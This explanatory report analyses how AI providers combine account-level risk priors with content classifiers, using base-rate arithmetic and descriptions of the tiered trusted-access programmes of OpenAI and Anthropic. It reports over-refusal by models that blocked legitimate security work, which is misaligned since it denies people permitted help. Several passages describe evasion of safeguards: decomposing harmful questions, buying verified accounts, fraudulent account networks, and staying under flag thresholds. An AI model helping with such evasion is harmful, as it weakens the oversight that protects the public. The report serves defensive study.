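# Combining user-level risk priors with content classifiers when dangerous users are rare and strategic

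## What is a user-level risk prior, and why combine it with a content classifier?

Companies that offer large language models screen requests for signs of misuse, and some now adjust that screening to the user. A user-level risk prior, a term borrowed from Bayesian statistics, is the company's estimate of the probability that a user is dangerous, made before it judges the current request. Here, a dangerous user is someone who would use the model to cause serious harm if able to, for instance by building a biological weapon or shutting down a hospital network. Such people are presumably very rare, perhaps one user in a million, though nobody has a good count.

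One reason to consider the user is that some requests read the same whoever sends them. Suppose someone pastes in the public notice of a flaw in server software and asks whether an attacker could really exploit it. A system administrator would ask this to decide how urgently to patch, while an intruder would ask it to decide whether the flaw is worth pursuing. Both can type the same sentence, so a program that reads only that sentence can't tell them apart. Such requests are usually called dual-use, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as another example. An attacker can also use dual-use requests deliberately. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes how one plainly harmful biology question can be split into a series of ordinary technical ones.

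Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem as a defender in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. Staff tried to use commercial models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

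Some of this is crude filtering, which better classifiers could fix. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models code with 430 software flaws and asked for an explanation of each flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working exploit. Security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker, and the ratings divided those requests into safe and risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones, because they turned down every proof of concept, harmless or not. Finer distinctions are possible, since the experts agreed in 82% of paired judgements on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky. But the ratings measure what an answer could do, not who wants it, so a model that matched them perfectly would still give the administrator and the intruder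 the same reply.

Asking users to explain themselves helps little, because the explanation is only more text. When Saebo and colleagues put a line of context before the request, such as that the user was a security engineer or a student with a lab assignment, three of the five models they tested hardly changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer of the safe requests. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky ones, and in the worst case its refusal rate fell from 55% to 21%. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from 2024 refused legitimate requests from a student cyber-defence competition more often when the requests mentioned authorisation (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%), possibly because people trying to trick a model also claim authorisation. Wybitul concludes that context is useful only if it is hard to fabricate, which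 means getting it from outside the conversation. Even *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) concedes that the relevant facts about a user often cannot be deduced from a single prompt.

### The two signals

A content classifier is a model that scores a request, a response or a whole conversation for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage version. The first stage is a detector that uses very little compute. It monitors the main model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the exchange. In a month of live traffic, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that gives every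 token (a word or piece of a word) a harm score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. With the threshold set so that at most 5% of a set of difficult but benign conversations would trigger an alert, the detector caught 93.1% of harmful passages.

A user-level prior draws on what the provider knows about the account instead. It need not be an explicit number. A rule that lets staff of verified laboratories ask about pathogens contains a prior, because it treats them as safer than other users. By contrast, *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) computes an explicit trust score between 0 and 1 from the user's record of safe and unsafe messages, with more weight on recent ones, and from what trusted third parties report about such things as job title. The score is not a probability of danger, and a patient user can raise the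 part based on past messages by sending harmless ones for a while.

That last weakness is general. A dangerous user has every reason to look innocent, so it matters how much each input costs to choose.

| What the provider may know | Can the user choose it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Identity documents | No, if the check is good; but a user can buy or borrow an account that has already passed |
| Organisation | Yes, if the user merely states it; no, if the organisation has to confirm it |
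| Payment method | Fairly cheaply, by paying with another card or through a reseller |
| Device and network | Yes, for anyone careful enough to use a second device or a proxy |
| Account age | Only by waiting, or by buying an old account |
| Past flags | Yes, by behaving well or by starting again with a new account |
| Links to banned accounts | Only with discipline, since one shared card or device can give the link away |

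The best price data are for an even weaker check, a code texted to a phone. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) tracked what vendors charge to pass this check for a fake account. The average over a year was $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo-ID rules apply. These prices are for social media, shopping and similar accounts, but a phone check alone is unlikely to be much harder to pass at an AI provider. Stronger checks raise the price but don't stop sales. *SecuritySnack*, a research note from the security company DomainTools, records sellers who advertise accounts that have already passed a national identity check.

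A signal that is hard to fake may still be uninformative. A passport establishes who someone is and deters misuse by making them traceable, but a person planning an attack may well have a genuine one. Past flags can be informative, but a user can escape them by opening a new account. For example, according to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a run of slightly reworded versions of a refused request is a strong sign that someone is trying to get round the safeguards.

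### How the two combine

Six terms are enough to do the arithmetic.

- The base rate is the share of dangerous users in a population or group.
- The true-positive rate, also known as recall, is the share of dangerous users (or requests) that the system flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent users (or requests) that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.
- The threshold is the classifier score above which the system acts. Lowering it catches more of the dangerous and more of the innocent.
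- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is from a dangerous user than from an innocent one. For a flag, it equals the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate.

Bayes' rule says how to update a probability on new evidence, and it is simplest in odds. (A probability of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4.)

odds of danger after the evidence = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

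The user-level prior gives the odds that a user is dangerous before the content classifier's result is known, and the result multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and its classifier flags 90% of dangerous users and 1% of innocent ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 90. If the provider knows nothing else about a user, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 999,999 to 90 to 999,999, a probability of about 1 in 11,000. Now suppose account data identify a group in which 1 user in 10,000 is dangerous. A flagged member of that group has a probability of about 1 in 112 of being dangerous. That is still below 1%, but it is about a hundred times higher than without the account data, with the same classifier.

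The multiplication is valid only if the likelihood ratio holds within the group. Suppose the riskier group contains many penetration testers, people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. They set off a cyber classifier far more often than other innocent users do. If the false-positive rate in the group is 10% instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9, and the chance that a flagged user in the group is dangerous is about 1 in 1,100, about a tenth of what a 1% rate would imply. Past flags raise a similar problem when they come from the same classifier as the new one, because a hobbyist whose vocabulary triggered a false flag in March will probably trigger another in April. Counting both flags as independent evidence makes the hobbyist look much more dangerous than they are.

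A likelihood ratio calculated from published figures may not apply to individual users. Dividing the 93.1% detection rate that Alfano and colleagues report by their 5% false-positive rate gives a ratio of about 19, but the first figure is measured on harmful passages and the second on whole, difficult benign conversations. Neither is a rate per user. A dangerous user may send only three harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones. Innocent users can also send thousands of requests, and each request is another chance for a false flag.

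### Gate, threshold shift and queue

A provider can put the combined information to work in three ways, and they fail differently.

When used as a gate, the prior decides who gets access to a capability. Wybitul proposes using classifiers to sort a model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and then checking whether the user has the credentials that the category requires. Everyday questions would need no credentials, and plainly harmful requests would be refused whoever sent them. Vetted users who get looser safeguards form a verified tier. Trusted-access programmes for security professionals work roughly like this. OpenAI's application form for one of them, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that its identification requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

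When used as a threshold shift, the prior changes how suspicious content must be before the system acts, so the system may answer one user's request and refuse the same request from another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an adjustment of this type, in which the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. The guardrail of Hu and colleagues is between a gate and a threshold shift. It lets through content that fails the safety check if the user's trust score is high enough, and the required score depends on the user group and the question.

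The prior can also be used to order a review queue, so that it decides whose conversations human reviewers look at first. This doesn't block any answers, but the model may already have helped a dangerous user by the time a reviewer looks. It also takes up reviewers' hours, which the usual error rates do not measure. For example, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a detector for instructions that attackers hide in the material a model reads. In one configuration, the detector referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person. Its recall was 94.77% if referrals count as catches and 0.80% if they don't.

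### Persons and accounts

Danger belongs to people, whereas a provider sees accounts. The two come apart often enough to spoil the arithmetic.

One person may hold many accounts. Anthropic has described proxy services that resell access to its Claude models through networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a company statement that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and that new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. The network's customers wanted to copy the model's abilities, but people trying to cause a catastrophe could use the same method. In the invented population, suppose that each of the 100 dangerous users opens ten accounts and everybody else has one. The base rate among accounts is then about 1 in 100,000, ten times the rate among people. A higher base rate by itself helps detection, but each account shows only a tenth of what its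 owner does, and banning one account doesn't stop the owner.

An account may also represent more than one person. A company's account can serve thousands of employees, all of whom are then judged by the company's good reputation. When someone sells an account, the buyer inherits its age and clean record, so the prior still describes the seller. Payment and device data are weak evidence of whether someone is dangerous, but they may be most useful for working out which accounts belong to the same person and whether an account has changed hands.

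A prior can therefore be right about groups on average and still be wrong about particular people. This matters for catastrophic misuse because a handful of people could account for nearly all the harm. Whether a user-level prior helps against them depends on who they are. It will assign a higher risk to careless amateurs with new accounts and a history of refused requests, but it will lower the safeguards for trained specialists with real jobs, real documents and no flags.

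## How do AI providers use what they know about a user?

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their safeguards for some users, and OpenAI also tightens them for others. Most of what the two companies publish about this concerns cybersecurity, where honest professionals often trigger the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as the strategy on which the leading labs were converging, because it lets them sell their most cyber-capable models and still control who uses them. Selective access is a gate, and OpenAI has since added a threshold shift. Both companies also run review queues but write much less about them.

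### OpenAI's gate: Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for security professionals, now called Daybreak, began as Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants go through a government ID check, further identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and a review of signals such as device health. Organisations describe their security work and name the workspace they plan to use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor concerns how much good the access would do, not how dangerous the applicant is, so two applicants who look equally safe could get different answers.

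An example in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approving a user changes what a model will do. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites run on. GPT-5.5 with default settings refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. For a user vetted for trusted access, the same model writes the exploit along with a vulnerable server to try it on. If that user then asks it to attack a live address, it refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, complies with that request.

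An OpenAI model may refuse a request because it was trained to, or monitors outside the model may block the exchange. In August 2026, OpenAI split trusted access into two tiers that roughly correspond to these two layers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the outside blocks but keeps the model's own refusals. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to refuse less.

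On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting round a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue has a much larger effect on less extreme requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 90% of proof-of-concept exploits with Blue, compared with 5% without it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 92% and 2.4%. A prior that acts only on the outside classifiers therefore has a large effect when the model is willing to answer, but very little when it has learned to refuse.

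Blue approval now gives users less than it once did. By late November 2026, OpenAI applied standard safeguards to Blue users of GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also had Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so a freelance researcher who has passed every check open to them still gets reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on the strongest models. Although nothing about the researcher has changed, the stronger models can do more damage, so OpenAI asks for stronger evidence before it loosens their safeguards.

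The hardware keys address the risk that the person logged in is not the person OpenAI checked. Anyone who steals an account inherits its permissions, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats in the Astra card. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that replaces password login with passkeys or physical keys, shortens sessions, and turns off account recovery by email or text message. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a user's access either, so an attacker cannot get in by tricking them. In June 2026, OpenAI began requiring this setting for individuals with access to the most permissive models, and since September it has required a physical key from every individual in Daybreak. Biometric Update notes that members who don't comply drop back to standard access.

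OpenAI's verification process has malfunctioned at least once. In August 2026 OpenAI told some individual Blue users that it had corrected a technical fault in the process and removed their access, and it asked those it had emailed to verify again. It did not say how many accounts the fault affected, or whether anyone had wrongly been given access. At that time applicants who failed verification had no right to retry or appeal, and support staff could not override the result.

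Providers also vet users in biology. OpenAI reviews an organisation and its proposed use before admitting it to Trusted Access for Biology Research, which permits some dual-use help but not the highest-risk categories. Anthropic exempted some vetted customers from its biology classifiers before it built the cyber programme described next.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's verification programme for security work had a single level of access until October 2026. It now has three, and the levels that permit more dangerous work require stricter checks (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

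| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Photo ID, plus business details for an organisation; multi-factor login |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | The above, plus background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of past security work |
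| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | The above with stricter device controls, plus an in-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic gives approved users "reduced blocking classifiers", but warns that these may still block permitted work while it reduces false positives. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

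For the middle tier, Anthropic asks for proof that takes time to accumulate. A small testing firm with no accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted report or client reference from the past twelve months. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself in a public registry or on a certificate issuer's page, which fits Wybitul's advice to get context from outside the conversation.

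Anthropic lists five eligibility factors: the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can verify the organisation, the legal environment in which it operates, the customers it ultimately serves and the tier it wants. Only some of these concern the applicant's own intentions. Under the legal environment, Anthropic considers whether someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because those firms are more likely to pass the capabilities on. An honest firm can therefore be a poor risk, because Anthropic is estimating the chance that a dangerous person ends up with the capability, whether or not that person is the applicant.

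Banks make similar judgements about customers who might launder money, and AI companies have openly borrowed the method. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes bank-style identity vetting for users who want dual-use capabilities, with "enhanced due diligence" for customers tied to high-risk jurisdictions. It also suggests that applicants submit a statement of intended use for review, much as universities require of scientists who plan dual-use experiments. OpenAI also restricts Daybreak for what it calls high-risk entities and jurisdictions, and a restriction by jurisdiction applies the same prior to everyone in a country.

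### A stricter boundary for risky accounts

Gates reward users for proving something good about themselves. OpenAI's threshold shift works the other way, by penalising accounts that look bad.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to follow either of two cybersecurity policies. Under the standard policy, the model helps with many dual-use requests. Under the adjusted policy, which OpenAI applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk, the model refuses most of them. The model itself responds differently, so no classifier score has to change. OpenAI has also widened the context that its monitors examine for these accounts.

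Astra has a second boundary for biology as well, which OpenAI can switch on in "high-risk scenarios". The Astra card does not tie those scenarios to particular accounts. With this stricter boundary on, the model scored 0.977 on a measure of how often it responds safely. A model that refused everything would score 1, so needless refusals have to be measured separately. The card does this for the standard boundary, under which the model avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of benign biology requests, but not for the stricter one. Needless refusals under the stricter boundary would fall on innocent users whom OpenAI has wrongly flagged.

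The Astra card describes how OpenAI comes to treat an account as higher risk, but it gives no formula. When an account's activity passes certain monitoring thresholds, OpenAI may escalate it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The company looks for signs such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or a pattern that escalates towards harm. It can then add monitoring, move the account to a more restrictive configuration, remove access to the frontier cyber or biology capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It can also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which suits penetration testers because their ordinary work will trip the thresholds and they can prove their profession. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

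Since the flag comes largely from earlier alarms, a new alarm on the same account is not independent evidence. OpenAI addresses a related problem in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to make the same mistakes. But it does not report how much their errors still overlap.

When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, one account can stand for many people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for the models the company considers most capable in cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model, and a customer who needs it back in less than seven days has to contact support. By default, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user. If the business attaches a unique identifier to each end user's traffic, OpenAI can instead cut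 off only that user, after human review and warnings. The identifier lets OpenAI keep a separate record for each user without revealing who they are, but the business has to assign it honestly.

OpenAI has another way to carry suspicion from one conversation to the next, which it calls safety context. The Astra card defines it as a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how it works. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about it, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. If the note is relevant to a serious concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT takes the note into account and may refuse to give details it would otherwise have given. For example, an innocuous-looking question about a place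 or a substance is more concerning if the same user threatened someone the week before.

These notes are a user-level prior written in words rather than numbers. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, with scenarios spread over several conversations, they improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI built these scenarios to be hard, so the gain in ordinary use is presumably smaller. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A wrong note could make the model warier of an innocent person in later conversations, though only for as long as OpenAI keeps the note. In May 2026 the system covered self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might explore biology and cybersecurity later. The Astra card likewise reports tests of the system on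 self-harm and violence, but not on biology or cybersecurity, where a single user could do the most damage.

### Review queues and data retention

At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks whether each conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety assesses how dangerous the response is and blocks it if necessary. For riskier uses, another detector monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If it detects a suspicious pattern, it pauses the output until another check clears or blocks it.

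All of these judge content. OpenAI uses what it knows about the user afterwards, when repeated alarms on one account move it up for review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also mentions automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations, and the company gives its reasons in *Our commitment to zero data retention*. People may probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across several accounts or pass off an attack as routine research, and a single exchange may not show any of this. Neither company explains how human reviewers prioritize cases, or whether a verified identity lowers a user's priority for review.

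The verification programmes depend on review. Some business customers have an arrangement under which the provider keeps none of their prompts or responses, but Anthropic requires data retention from nearly everyone in the Cyber Verification Program. Many security firms dislike this condition, but without it Anthropic could not look for misuse by users for whom it has loosened its classifiers. It makes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it plans to let eligible firms store the data in cloud systems they control. By default, the programme also requires that a person be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service does not support this yet, so only customers with an exemption can use the programme there.

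A verified user gives up some privacy in exchange for fewer blocks. Anthropic then relies less on blocking harmful answers and more on detecting them later. That may work well when causing harm takes weeks of follow-up questions, but poorly when a single exploit is enough.

### Two designs from research

Researchers had sketched systems of both types before the companies deployed theirs. The trust-score guardrail that Hu and colleagues published in 2024 starts from the example of a police officer who needs sensitive information for work but gets the same refusal as everyone else. The system scores the user's record and confirmed attributes separately, then combines the two scores and compares the result with the required level. For highly sensitive questions, it also adds examples to the model's prompt to steer the answer to the user's level of trust, a technique called in-context learning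 that adapts the model without retraining it.

The weights given to a user's record and confirmed attributes can affect who gets an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the two count equally and that a question requires a composite score of at least 0.6. A stranger with a spotless record (1.0) and no confirmed attributes (0) scores 0.5 and is refused. An officer with a confirmed role (0.9) and a middling record (0.5) scores 0.7 and gets an answer. If the record counted for 70% instead, the stranger would score 0.7 and the officer 0.62, so both would get an answer. Hu and colleagues evaluated how well the guardrail adapts to users with different needs. Testing whether a high score also means a low risk of serious harm would require data on real offenders.

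Wybitul's 2025 proposal asks users for credentials instead of relying on a score, and the credentials required depend on the risk category of the output. For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests commercial identity checks or ORCID, the registry that gives researchers a permanent identifier, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user. A check this cheap is meant mainly to leave a trail for investigators and deter people who don't want to leave one, not to tell good users from bad ones. High-risk categories would rely on certificates already held by people who handle dangerous materials professionally.

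Wybitul also describes a version that would not depend on reading the output. The developer would confine specialised knowledge, such as virology, to one part of the network, called an expert module. If a question activated that module, a mechanism outside the model would check the company's database for the user's authorisation. A cleverly disguised question would still need the virology module to answer it, so the disguise would not avoid the check. This design is attractive if developers can keep the knowledge in one place, but Wybitul only outlines it and did not build or test it. The companies' programmes are close to the simpler version, but they use a few broad tiers instead of Wybitul's many categories.

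### What the companies do not publish

The companies do publish error rates for content. The Astra card reports a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, were 66.2% and 99%. These results give a likelihood ratio of about 18 for Astra and about 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the ratios apply to requests and not to users. Astra's safeguards catch more bad requests, but each refusal is weaker evidence that the request was bad.

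OpenAI also publishes estimates of how often its models' answers will violate its policies. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of past conversations and counted the violations. From this, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.5 and found that the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

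In the documents described here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives comparable figures for users. They don't give the probability that a flagged, ordinary or verified account belongs to a dangerous user. They also don't give the share of accounts that OpenAI treats as higher risk, how many of those turned out to be innocent, or how often people in a verified tier have misused their access. OpenAI writes in *Cybersecurity checks* that the systems behind its access limits "are still being calibrated", but doesn't say against what. There are good reasons to withhold some of this information, since exact thresholds would help people stay just below them. But a false-positive rate for the high-risk flag would be of little use to an attacker, and without one an outsider can't tell whether a flagged account has one chance in ten of belonging to a dangerous user or one in a hundred thousand.

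## How much does a flag mean when dangerous users are rare?

A classifier can make very few mistakes and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags. In the invented population of 100 million users, 100 of them dangerous, suppose a content classifier flags 95% of dangerous users and 0.1% of innocent ones. It then flags 95 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones. Its precision is just under 0.1%, or about one dangerous user in every 1,050 flagged.

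Bayes' rule, written for precision, gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When the base rate is very low, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Catching all 100 dangerous users instead of 95 would raise precision only from 0.095% to 0.1%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would double it. For half of the flags to be correct, false positives generally have to be about as rare as dangerous users. Here, the classifier could flag only 95 innocent users out of 100 million, a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

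An imprecise flag can still be useful. In the example, it narrows 100 million users to about 100,000, including 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for nine people. A large provider could afford that, although ten minutes may not be enough to recognise a dangerous user. Banning everyone flagged would be much harder to justify, because the provider would remove over a thousand innocent users for each dangerous one.

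The absence of a flag also means little. An unflagged user has about a one in 20 million chance of being dangerous, but the chance was only one in a million before screening, and five dangerous users remain among the unflagged.

### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same arithmetic to computer security programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its error rates without considering how rare its target is.

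Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Intrusions therefore account for 20 of the million records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If every event spans ten records, that is two intrusions among 100,000 events a day.

If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises two real alarms and one false one a day, so about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% are real. Axelsson argued that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. The installation has a single security officer with other duties, and studies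 of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson therefore put the required false-positive rate near 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. The best detectors, including some that looked for known attack patterns, came close to meeting the requirement. But in tests run for DARPA, the US military's research agency, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

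The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends heavily on the unit. Suppose the installation has 24 accounts and the two daily intrusions come through two different accounts. Counted by account and day, the base rate is 1 in 12, and a false-positive rate of about 4.5% would give the same precision as before. The detector's performance is unchanged, with one false alarm a day alongside two real ones. The allowable rate is thousands of times higher only because an innocent account generates over 4,000 events a day, each of which could cause a false alarm. Axelsson acknowledged having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and recommended comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, which gives the same result in any unit.

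His other assumptions are easier to dispute. He guessed the figure of two intrusions a day, treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and took the tolerance for false alarms from industrial plants because nobody had studied it in computer security. An AI provider may have a review team, or its classifier may refuse requests with no human involved, in which case false flags frustrate users rather than an operator. A provider that fears a catastrophe might also accept far more than one false alarm for every real one. Axelsson's 50% therefore need not apply to every provider, but precision depends on the base rate whatever target a provider chooses.

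### The polygraph table

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, as an example from security screening shows. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical lie-detector screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a test more accurate than the research supported and gives the results at two thresholds. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the report's counts.

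| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 5 | 51 |

At the stricter threshold, the test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly. The more sensitive threshold catches eight spies but wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees. The Council called the choice between the two thresholds unacceptable.

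In this example, spies are a thousand times more common than dangerous users are in the invented population of AI users. With a base rate of one in a million, a flagged person would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being dangerous at one of the same two thresholds and about a 1 in 20,000 chance at the other.

The Council advised any agency that used the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. It compared the polygraph with medical tests. Doctors sometimes use an imperfect test for a rare disease, but usually because a more accurate follow-up test exists, and the polygraph had none.

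The important question about an AI provider's review queue is whether it adds an independent check on the classifier's flags. In the example of 95 correct flags and 100,000 false ones, suppose a second check keeps 90% of the dangerous users and clears 99% of the innocent ones. That leaves about 86 dangerous users and 1,000 innocent ones, so about 8% of the remaining flags are correct. A third check of the same quality would leave 77 dangerous users and 10 innocent ones, and nearly nine flags in ten would be correct. These figures hold only if the checks' errors are independent. A reviewer who sees little beyond the alarming vocabulary that triggered the classifier will often repeat its error.

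Some evidence from AI safeguards suggests that the choice of second check matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Pairing a separate classifier with a detector that reads the model's internal activity stopped more of these attempts than pairing two separate classifiers. The two separate classifiers' scores were also more closely correlated, which would explain why the second added less. These tests measured missed attacks, but shared mistakes should likewise limit how many false flags a second check can catch.

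### From requests to users

Developers usually report error rates per request, because classifiers judge individual requests or exchanges. Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.01% per request, and each innocent user sends 1,000 requests, each with an independent chance of a false flag. The chance that a user gets no false flags is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%, so the classifier flags about 9.5% of innocent users at least once.

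Across 100 million users, that is 9.5 million people. Even if the classifier flags all 100 dangerous users, a flagged user has about a 1 in 95,000 chance of being dangerous. Keeping false flags to the 0.1% of users assumed earlier would require a false-positive rate of about one in a million per request.

False flags are unlikely to be independent, though. A toxicologist or a penetration tester may set off the classifier every day, while most people never will. In an extreme case, 0.1% of innocent users trigger it on 10% of their requests and nobody else triggers it. The average false-positive rate is still 0.01% per request, but the classifier flags 100,000 innocent users instead of 9.5 million. A provider has to count flagged users to tell the two cases apart, because the rate per request is the same in both.

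Repeated requests also produce more evidence against a dangerous user. Suppose that 1% of a dangerous user's requests set off the classifier, because most of what they ask is harmless. Over 1,000 requests they collect about ten flags, whereas an innocent user collects 0.1 on average. The provider can then act only on accounts with several flags, which separates dangerous users from innocent ones very well if innocent users' flags are independent.

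| Flags required before acting | Dangerous users caught (of 100) | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.5 million | 0.001% |
| 3 | 100 | about 15,400 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 99 | about 380 | 21% |
| 5 | 97 | about 8 | 93% |

Requiring five flags makes a classifier that looked hopeless very good, but almost all of the improvement comes from assuming that flags are independent. At the opposite extreme, all the false flags fall on the same 100,000 innocent users, who collect about 100 each, ten times as many as a dangerous user. Requiring five flags then removes almost none of these users, and precision stays at about 0.1%. Real traffic presumably lies somewhere between these cases, so counting flags will clear people flagged once by chance but not people whose work resembles an attack. A dangerous user who needs only three harmful answers will never reach five flags.

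### Waiting for more evidence

Waiting for more signals gives a dangerous user time to act. Ogut, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, treated this as a timing problem. They started from Axelsson's difficulty, which is that when hackers are a small share of users, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. Their waiting-time policies specify how long a company should wait after an alarm before acting.

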